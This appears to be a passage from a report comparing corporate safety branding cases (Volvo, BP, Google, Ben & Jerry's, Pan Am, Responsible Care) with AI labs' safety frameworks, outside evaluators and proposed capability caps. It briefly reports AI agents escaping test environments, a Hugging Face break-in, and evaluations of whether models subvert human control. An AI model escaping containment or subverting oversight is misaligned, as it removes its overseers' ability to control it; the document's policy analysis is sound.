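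Volvo withdrew the advertisements, paid Texas $316,250 for the investigation and bought space in 21 newspapers to apologize. Its advertising agency of 23 years resigned the account, which was worth $40 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Agency Steps Down Over Ad Flap* (1990). In 1991 the Federal Trade Commission fined Volvo and the agency $150,000 each. Volvo's payments to Texas and the commission totaled $466,250, a little over 1% of the account's annual value.

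Volvo said the commercial re-created a real 1988 event in Vermont, and that it had only just learned the cars had been altered. If the event did happen, the commercial used faked evidence for a claim that may have been true. An AI lab could do the same by rigging a demonstration of a model that is safe.

For its next crash commercial, Volvo's production company made the crew sign statements that they had used no tricks. It also hired two Los Angeles Dodgers employees, who normally timed fastballs with radar guns, to check the cars' speed. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, still criticized the commercial in the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return*. He said that the cars crashed at 30 miles an hour when most government tests used 35, and that the commercial should have shown a side crash, because side crashes killed three times as many people as rear ones. Volvo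 had shown that its test was honest, but it had still chosen which test to run, as AI labs often do when they publish safety results.

Volvo's brand survived, and the company kept safety at the center of its 1992 campaign. Volvo Cars' *Safety is in our DNA* still promotes the shared belt patent and a 2020 decision to limit new cars to 112 miles an hour. The commercial's fake stunt reflected on Volvo's marketing but gave buyers very little information about its cars, and they had plenty of other evidence. The US government had been publishing crash-test results since the late 1970s, and real accidents showed how well people survived in each model.

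### BP's advertising and the 2010 spill

Between 2000 and 2008, BP advertised itself as "Beyond Petroleum", with a green and yellow sun as its logo. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) reports that people surveyed during the campaign ranked BP as the greenest of the big oil companies. The campaign groups Greenpeace and CorpWatch had accused BP of greenwashing from the start. But no outside body certified its claims, and drivers could not tell how carefully it drilled.

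The Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010 released an estimated 205.8 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Barrage and colleagues compared BP stations with stations in areas without a BP station, before and after the spill. In May, BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, about 18% of a typical station's margin. Sales to drivers who paid with a company fleet card, the only sales in the data, fell by an average of 4.2% over the five months of the spill and by 7.5% in June, the worst month. Prices recovered after the spill ended, but sales stayed down.

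The economists then asked whether earlier advertising had made the reaction better or worse. BP may have advertised most where people already liked it, which would skew a simple comparison, so they used differences in the number of elections. Political commercials crowd out other advertising, so areas with more elections between 2000 and 2008 saw fewer BP ads, for reasons unrelated to how local drivers felt about oil.

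Advertising protected BP's prices. An extra $3.6 million of it in an area over those years reduced the fall by 1.44 cents a gallon, more than the average fall of 1.1 cents during the spill. That extra amount is more than twice the $1.64 million the average area had received. The protection was stronger in places with more hybrid cars and more support for environmental groups, where we might have expected people to feel most betrayed. The study found no such effect on fleet-card sales.

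BP also lost about 6% of its share of stations in areas with little exposure to the campaign, but had no detectable loss elsewhere. Barrage and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, because they couldn't account for other things BP and its competitors did to win over station owners.

This protection came from advertising, not from the kind of good environmental record that Flammer studied, and BP didn't deserve it. A national commission later traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors, and found that many of the decisions that raised the risk had saved them time and money. But the commission reported in 2011, after the period the study covers, so drivers choosing where to buy gas during that period could still believe that BP had been unlucky. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that juries favor admired companies only until they are convinced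 the companies are guilty.

Barrage and colleagues conclude that companies may have a reason to advertise environmental care without investing in it. That is a good reason to expect safety-washing in AI, but the advertising protected BP only from a backlash by drivers, which was never its biggest problem. BP pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 2012 and agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the criminal case. By 2018 it put the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion. Part of the drivers' backlash also fell on independent dealers, who own or lease most gas stations and had no part in the drilling.

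BP kept its name and its sun logo. In 2020 it made new environmental promises, including one to cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030, but it abandoned that target within five years.

### Google's motto and its employees

Google's founders explained "Don't be evil" in the company's 2004 prospectus as a willingness to give up some short-term gains to do good. Employees had good reason to take this seriously, because Google put the motto in their code of conduct. HRD's *Fired employees sue Google for breaching 'Don't be evil' contract* quotes the code's instruction to "speak up" if they saw something that wasn't right.

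Many Google employees held the company to its motto, "Don't be evil", in 2018, when they learned that it was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI in a program called Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. The signers argued that Google's history and motto set it apart, so similar work by Microsoft and Amazon was no excuse. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and days later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The motto changed what Google did because employees it needed were prepared to hold it to its words, though the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

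The next year, Google fired three engineers who had protested against possible work for US Customs and Border Protection. Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke sued in November 2021, claiming that Google had fired them for obeying its instruction to speak up. Google had said they broke its data security rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Fired Engineers Claim Google Failed to Honor Its Own ‘Don’t Be Evil’* (2021). The engineers denied leaking confidential documents.

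Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, disputed the objection that "evil" is too vague for a court. She told WHYY (*Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto*) that Google's contract allowed it to fire people for violating the motto, so the motto "must have meaning". Puffery is usually safe advertising because nobody has to act on it, but Google had required its staff to act on the motto. An AI lab that screens recruits for commitment to its mission, or judges their work by it, might give its employees a similar argument.

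In a statement quoted by Connecticut Public (2021), the engineers also accused Google of abandoning the motto while still wanting it to help the company's image. They said Google had realized that the motto was "costing it money and driving workers to organize." The engineers were suing Google, their former employer, but their accusation is consistent with the fact that by 2018 the company had moved the motto to the end of its code of conduct instead of openly dropping it.

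Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share democratic values should support national security. Employees had much less influence by then. Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and fired dozens of people in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with Israel.

Customers don't seem to have punished Google for any of this. Its annual revenue was about $3 billion when it published the motto and $350 billion in the year before it dropped the weapons pledge. Most people use its search engine because it is free and works well, and advertisers follow them.

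### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When Ben & Jerry's was sold to Unilever in 2000, it tried to protect its ethics with a contract that left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The decision cost it sales and angered some of Unilever's investors, so it was a clearer sign of conviction than a slogan. Unilever got around the decision in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company.

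Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in November 2024, accusing it of censoring the brand's statements on Gaza and other subjects. Unilever denied this. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest in September 2025, after 47 years. Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which introduced a code of conduct and retroactive term limits for Ben & Jerry's independent board. Six of the board's eight members left, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

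The board has had little success in court so far. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the suit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he found the merger agreement gave neither these directors nor the company's charitable foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf over the appointment and removal of directors. He let the directors' challenge to the new eligibility rules go forward, along with claims about missed payments.

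Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, 2026) that the appointments were improper and that the question was whether the brand would still "take stands that not everybody agrees with". A spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to its progressive values.

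The existing Ben & Jerry's Foundation had already lost its funding and its office. It says it will suspend operations on December 31 unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026).

Alfred (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*, reports that Unilever's 2025 audit of the foundation found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls. In a September court filing, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive behavior and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called this character assassination in response to her support for Palestinian rights. If the allegations about money are true, they show a weakness in leaving a company's ethical decisions to a small group that nobody else supervises, but they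 do not explain why an owner needed to control what the brand said about Gaza.

Magnum says the brand is thriving. It has an interest in saying so, but customers may well care more about the ice cream than about who sits on the board.

The dispute is a warning for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had formal authority, and their owner weakened it by changing who could serve. Anthropic's trustees are stronger in one respect, because they elect most of the company's main board, whereas Ben & Jerry's directors supervised a subsidiary's mission. Anthropic's founders also kept the deciding vote on most matters, while Cohen and Greenfield sold theirs. Anthropic's mission is therefore more at risk from its founders changing their minds than from a hostile owner.

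### Why airlines avoid the word "safe"

Airlines learned not to advertise safety at all. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, draws on the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules to keep mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements. Any of these might make people think of a crash.

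Pan Am broke the airline industry's taboo against advertising safety in the 1980s, when it promoted its security in response to a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, said this finally persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

Gioino thinks Dario Amodei is making Pan Am's mistake. When Amodei calls Anthropic the safe company, he implies that AI is unsafe, and people may apply that to Claude too. An Anthropic television commercial showed a burning house, facial recognition and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. Sam Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. Gioino accepts that such warnings impress engineers, safety researchers and business buyers, but thinks they would have trusted Anthropic anyway.

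The polls Gioino cites show that Americans distrust AI, but not that warnings caused the distrust. Amodei blames the industry for promising cures and other benefits that it hasn't yet delivered. Job losses or bad experiences with chatbots could also explain the distrust.

Pan Am's mistake may have been to advertise security that it wasn't providing, rather than to mention security at all. In 1992 a jury found the airline guilty of willful misconduct over its baggage security on Flight 103.

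Passengers today lose almost nothing when airlines leave safety out of their advertising, because others vouch for it. In the United States, one regulator licenses every airline and an independent agency investigates every crash. The accident record is public and very good, with seven fatal accidents worldwide in about 40 million flights in 2024. No regulator licenses AI models in this way, and if the labs stopped talking about the dangers of AI, the public would lose one of its few sources of information about them.

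Airlines avoided the subject of safety before they had a good safety record, however. They were already keeping mountains out of their advertisements in the 1930s, when flying was far more dangerous. Silence can evidently help sell tickets whether or not the planes are safe, so it may also help sell chatbot subscriptions. But Amodei says he wants laws and an industry-wide slowdown, and he is unlikely to get either if the public isn't worried. Flying became safer because investigators and regulators studied crashes in detail.

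Volvo's success also shows that a company can sell safety in a dangerous industry. Drivers know that cars crash, and they expect some cars to protect them better than others, whereas airline passengers mostly assume that any large airline will get them there safely. Business customers of AI are probably more like drivers, because they have seen models fail and can compare them, while someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday may be more like an airline passenger.

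### How far the cases apply to AI

| Company | What it claimed | Could outsiders check? | What went wrong | Known cost | Did the brand survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Its cars protect people in crashes | Yes, from crash tests and accidents | A rigged commercial in 1990 | $466,250 and a public apology | Yes, and it still sells safety |
| BP | It cared for the environment | Hardly, until an accident | The 2010 oil spill | Small losses at the pump; about $65 billion overall | The name and logo did, but the green promises shrank |
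| Google | It wouldn't be evil or, later, build AI weapons | Staff could, in part | Project Maven, the dismissals and the dropped pledge | A Pentagon contract, resignations and a lawsuit | The business did, but the weapons pledge didn't |
| Ben & Jerry's | It would pursue social justice under an independent board | Yes, its public stands were visible | A conflict with its owners from 2021 | Most of its board, a co-founder and its foundation's funding | Its owner says so, and a co-founder says it is being destroyed |
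| Pan Am | It was secure against terrorism | Passengers couldn't | The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 | 270 lives and large damages | No, it closed in 1991, though it had other financial problems |

Volvo's experience applies best to AI failures that happen often. Customers can count how many times a model invents facts or leaks data, and a lab with a good record on these could probably survive one dishonest demonstration. They can't build up a record of catastrophes in the same way. Suppose a lab had a constant yearly chance p of causing one. Its chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe would be

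(1 − p)<sup>5</sup>.

Even if p, the yearly risk, were 45%, the lab would have a 5% chance of five clean years. Five clean years are therefore strong evidence only against yearly risks above 45%. The risk also changes with every new model, so the early years are weak evidence about the later ones.

BP resembles an AI lab more closely, because outsiders couldn't judge how careful it was until there was an explosion. After a moderate accident, a lab's earlier advertising might well soften customers' reaction while the cause was still in doubt. Customers could react less strongly than BP's did in any case, since a driver can easily use another gas station, while a company that has built its software around Claude can't switch so easily. The comparison fails for the worst harms. BP survived to pay $65 billion, but no lab could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and after human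 extinction there would be nobody left to pay. A careless lab could profit from a false reputation for years without ever paying for the harm it caused.

Google's case is the closest comparison for other AI labs, because it involved AI, a pledge like theirs, and the kind of researchers they all want to hire. But Google's employees were objecting to a contract that already existed, and the directors of Ben & Jerry's knew exactly which sales they wanted to stop. An Anthropic researcher or trustee who wanted to stop a training run would have to rely on a forecast that colleagues could sincerely disagree with.

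Aviation's system for reporting near misses would be more useful for the labs to copy than its silence. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, so investigators can learn from them before a crash happens. When models broke out of their test environments in 2026, those were near misses of a kind, and California now requires large developers to report serious incidents. But aviation investigators know from past crashes which near misses matter most. There is no such history for AI catastrophes, so nobody can say how much more dangerous a lab with ten escapes is than a lab with two.

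## Effects on the rest of the AI industry

One AI lab can't protect the public from other labs just by being careful itself. Near-miss reporting made flying safer because pilots from every airline could use it. Anthropic aims to influence other labs through a "race to the top", in which its example changes how rivals behave. If this works, safety branding benefits people who never use Claude, and the public might have reason to welcome it even from a company that sometimes overstates its own care.

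### A causal claim with three links

Amodei explains the mechanism in the essay that announced the training delay. He writes that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. He emphasizes recruitment most. He says many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

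For a safety brand to improve practices at rival companies, the company has to adopt a practice that outsiders can see, the practice has to benefit the company, and rivals have to copy it because they want the same benefit. The last condition is the hardest to check. A rival might adopt one of Anthropic's practices because a government demanded it, or because the same adviser had recommended it to both companies. The public would still get the safer practice, but Anthropic's brand would deserve little of the credit.

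Amodei knows what reasons his recruits give for joining, though he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He knows less about what rival labs did next. A lab can show interest in a safety practice by mentioning it in job advertisements, without changing how it trains or releases models. The labs could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the reasons people gave for declining their offers, but none has done so.

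### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework and its main rivals followed, but governments were also pressing for such policies almost from the beginning.

| Date | What happened | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy | Britain was asking leading labs for their safety policies before its November summit |
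| December 2023 | OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework | The summit had just taken place |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework | A second summit, in Seoul, was four days away |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks | Britain and South Korea announced the promise at the summit |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks, xAI's as a draft | The Seoul deadline fell that month |
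| September 2025 | California enacted SB 53 | Frameworks became a legal duty for large developers |

OpenAI's framework is the best evidence for Anthropic's theory. OpenAI was Anthropic's most direct competitor for researchers, and it released its framework three months after Anthropic's, with no deadline requiring it to. But OpenAI had already told the British government that it was working on such a policy. Both companies had also been hearing about the idea from ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that advised Anthropic on its policy and was recommending similar ones to other labs.

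The later adopters fit the government explanation better. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks and found that more than half had announced them in 2025. If competition for recruits had been the main cause, we would expect more scattered dates, and we wouldn't expect Meta and xAI, which never marketed themselves as cautious, to publish in the same month as Microsoft and Amazon.

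Government pressure also had limits. Governments set no penalty for breaking the Seoul promise, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that made it but had not published a framework, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu. IBM only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

The two explanations can both be partly right. Officials in Seoul asked companies to set thresholds of danger, tie safeguards to each one, and commit not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below the thresholds. Anthropic had published a working example of this eight months earlier. Governments can more easily ask an industry for something that one of its members already does. SB 53 likewise mostly required what the leading labs had said they were doing. Anthropic probably influenced the later adopters more through governments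 that borrowed its idea than through recruits who turned down job offers at Amazon.

### What the copies left out

A company can publish a safety framework with the same headings as Anthropic's but promise much less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the frameworks share a basic structure, including tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. The contents differ more. Nvidia and Cohere emphasize the risks of particular uses rather than catastrophic risks, while xAI and Magic, a coding start-up, rely heavily on benchmark scores.

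*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 of these documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, partly because AI is a younger field than the industries that set the standard. But the paper also calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices already present across the 12 frameworks.

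That figure casts doubt on the race to the top. If rivals reliably copied each other's good practices, the highest-scoring company should be close to 52%, since it could read all the other frameworks for free, but it was 17 points short. Companies seem to have copied the general form of the frameworks much faster than the strictest provisions.

Companies also generally failed to specify the level of capability at which they would pause development. The Seoul signatories had promised not to go ahead if they couldn't contain the risks, but that promise means little without a specified threshold.

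Anthropic may also have copied its competitors. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements in April 2025, and by then Google DeepMind had begun to present its security levels as recommendations for the whole field. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its own unconditional promise to pause. It cited other reasons, and we can't show that it was copying them. But a company whose competitors have less demanding frameworks has a reason to weaken its own, and the three leading frameworks resembled each other more after Anthropic's change.

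### Outside evaluators

The industry had a second chance to copy Anthropic in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei also asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies, so he wasn't relying only on the race to the top.

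Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on September 12, the day Amodei's essay appeared, when no government had asked for it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included outside evaluators, came 17 days later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the accord's signatories.

The government explanation therefore fails for the pledge itself, but the Hugging Face break-in is another possible explanation. OpenAI needed to restore confidence in its handling of AI agents, and it had already let METR and Redwood Research investigate the incident in August. It might have invited evaluators in without prompting from Anthropic, but it is very unlikely to have independently chosen the same wording on the same day.

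Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. The announcement cited both the company's own pledge and the accord. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Information about METR's terms at Anthropic comes from Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Information about Apollo's terms comes mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and its other announcements.

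| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it |
| Tools | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools Anthropic's own risk teams use | Access limited to what the assessment needs |
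| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

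Several researchers thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed free to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thought these conversations were important because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

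The other arrangements are narrower than Apollo's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work, but he was still glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, which made the program look complete.

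Anthropic's arrangement is more open, but competition limits it too. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and its finding that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. The report disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason on both safety and commercial grounds, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the decision.

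Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programs "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. We can compare the access at the two labs, but we can judge how much weight the findings carry only when an evaluator objects and a lab has to choose between acting on the objection and keeping to its schedule.

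Even so, this episode is better evidence for a race to the top than the frameworks are. A rival matched Anthropic's promise within hours, before the government had asked, and two months later it let outsiders in. The rival's promise was weaker than Anthropic's, as had also happened with the frameworks.

### Limits on how capable models may become

OpenAI led the next exchange when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in November showing how well the company's models had predicted text since GPT-3.5. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted the industry to base shared limits on this measure, known as perplexity.

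A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p<sub>N</sub>, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N, and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, each lab would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross a limit only after reaching an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

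On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further by calling for labs to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They posted this hours after Anthropic announced its training delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The timing suggests the companies were competing to look more responsible, but Pachocki's figures had come out earlier, so at least part of the proposal predated Anthropic's announcement.

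*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the published figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. But publishing them also earned the company praise from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in 2024 after losing confidence in it. He thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!"

Anthropic had proposed its own measurements that autumn. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. But the company hadn't published its loss. Its chief science officer did so on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and said he was responding "in kind".

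This episode included all three steps of the race to the top. OpenAI disclosed something to its own disadvantage, won credit for it, and a rival matched the disclosure within weeks. The race therefore doesn't seem to need a company with a safety brand to go first, only rivals that care which of them looks more responsible. That competition may have come from Anthropic's years of branding or from the public alarm of 2026.

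Kaplan was less enthusiastic about using loss as a limit. Loss measures a model only after pretraining, so it misses what the model learns later through reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems and behaving well. He also thinks labs could easily game the measure, and that a cap would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a margin of 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading labs, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and a year's improvement would take about 23 months. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over exactly because, as Kaplan also objects,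 labs under a cap would have more reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

A lab also has an interest in which measure the industry picks. A cap on perplexity would first stop the lab with the best pretraining, while a cap on computing power would favor labs that use theirs efficiently. Kaplan's criticisms may be both right and convenient for Anthropic. By December 4 the two companies had exchanged measurements and ideas, but neither had accepted a numerical limit.

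### How a safety brand can lower standards

Conditional promises are the most direct danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do. Two labs with such clauses can keep each other's safeguards in place, since neither may relax them until the other has. But a third lab that never promised anything can free both from these commitments by launching a dangerous model without safeguards. The industry's standard then depends on the least careful company able to build such a model, and several companies already get failing grades from the Future of Life Institute.

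These clauses are useful because a lab may promise more if it can match its rivals than if it would have to stop alone. But it can match them only if somebody checks what they do, which is another reason for outside evaluators to work at every lab.

Rivals can also define themselves against a safety brand. David Sacks called Anthropic's warnings fear-mongering, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". When people identify a safety practice with one company, and that company with one side in politics, a competitor that adopts the practice appears to take that side. This might help explain why OpenAI credited its evaluators to Trump's accord rather than to a pledge it had made in response to Anthropic, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

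The accord is also evidence against the worst version of this worry, that safety would become a partisan cause only one company could support. Six companies signed it under an administration that had tried to ban Anthropic from government work, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned". However, Basu sums up the terms as the companies pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves, so they may have kept the word "safety" but given up some of what safety advocates meant by it.

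Recruitment can also lower standards. Amodei's mechanism depends on worried researchers turning down Anthropic's rivals, which leaves those rivals with fewer employees who will object to a careless release. When Jan Leike and John Schulman moved to Anthropic, OpenAI lost two of its most senior advocates of alignment research. Google's employees got the company to drop Project Maven in 2018 because thousands of them objected and still worked there. If a safety brand gathers most of the worried researchers in one lab, that lab may become more careful while the average lab becomes less so. The net effect on the industry depends on whether rivals respond to losing these researchers by copying the practice that attracted them or by hiring replacements who don't share their concerns.

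A credible company also lends legitimacy to the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares while he wrote about slowing down. Karpf doesn't think the industry, or Amodei in particular, should be trusted to regulate itself. A thoughtful chief executive can make self-regulation look adequate to officials who would otherwise pass a law. Amodei has asked for laws, which counts in his favor, though Washington has so far responded with a voluntary accord.

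Amodei writes that the race to the top works better when the careful company is in the lead, because it can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's success leads rivals to study its models as well as its safety policies.

### The chemical industry's shared badge

The American chemical industry tried something like the accord after gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. In 1988, the industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a program that a Canadian association had started. Every member had to adopt the program's principles and its codes of practice for health, safety and the environment. At first the association had no outside inspectors and didn't expel members that ignored the codes.

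Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), using government records of toxic emissions from chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation without doing the work.

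In later research, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that the program raised pollution at members' plants relative to similar plants outside it. But in a separate study, they found that members' plants had far fewer accidents. An accident can close a plant, kill its workers and make the news, so a company has its own reasons to prevent one, whereas neighbors may never notice slightly higher emissions. By analogy, a voluntary AI accord might do more to prevent embarrassing escapes by AI agents than to slow the gradual growth of risks that outsiders can't see.

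The chemical industry needed a shared badge because the public couldn't tell careful companies from careless ones. After Bhopal, other American chemical companies' shares fell too, although they had nothing to do with the plant. This reaction can be reasonable. Suppose people think every company in an industry has the same yearly chance of an accident, either 2% or 10%, and consider the two equally likely. Their estimate for each company is then 6%. When one company has an accident, the higher figure becomes five times as likely as the lower one, so people should raise their estimate for every other company to about 8.7%, even though those companies haven't changed anything.

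Shared blame weakens each company's reason to be careful. If an accident would cost five labs $50 billion in lost business, divided equally, the lab that caused it would bear only $10 billion. A precaution that costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of the accident by 10 percentage points would save the industry $5 billion on average, but save the lab that pays for it only $1 billion. That lab would be better off skipping the precaution and hoping the other labs take it. In practice the lab at fault would lose more than an equal share, which gives it more reason to be careful, but still too little as long as some of the damage falls on others.

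A brand can partly protect a company from the damage caused by another company's accident. Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found that chemical companies that had disclosed more about their environmental risks before Bhopal lost less of their share value afterward. Investors apparently treated disclosure as a sign that a company was better prepared. But Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that Responsible Care had also reduced the harm that one company's accident did to the others. Together with the earlier findings on emissions, that means membership protected companies' reputations even though they had not cut pollution faster than non-members.

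AI labs already share a reputation. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and in November nonprofits sued five companies at once. A careful lab therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful too, which makes Anthropic's support for binding rules easier to believe.

The White House Accord has the same weakness that Responsible Care had in its early years. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules, and all six signatories can cite it whatever they do next. It does call for outside auditors, which the chemical association didn't require until the 2000s. But each company negotiates how much access its auditors get, so two labs can meet the same commitment on very different terms, as the arrangements at Anthropic and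 OpenAI show. Although California could fine a lab for breaking its own framework, no one can fine a lab for giving its auditors too little access.
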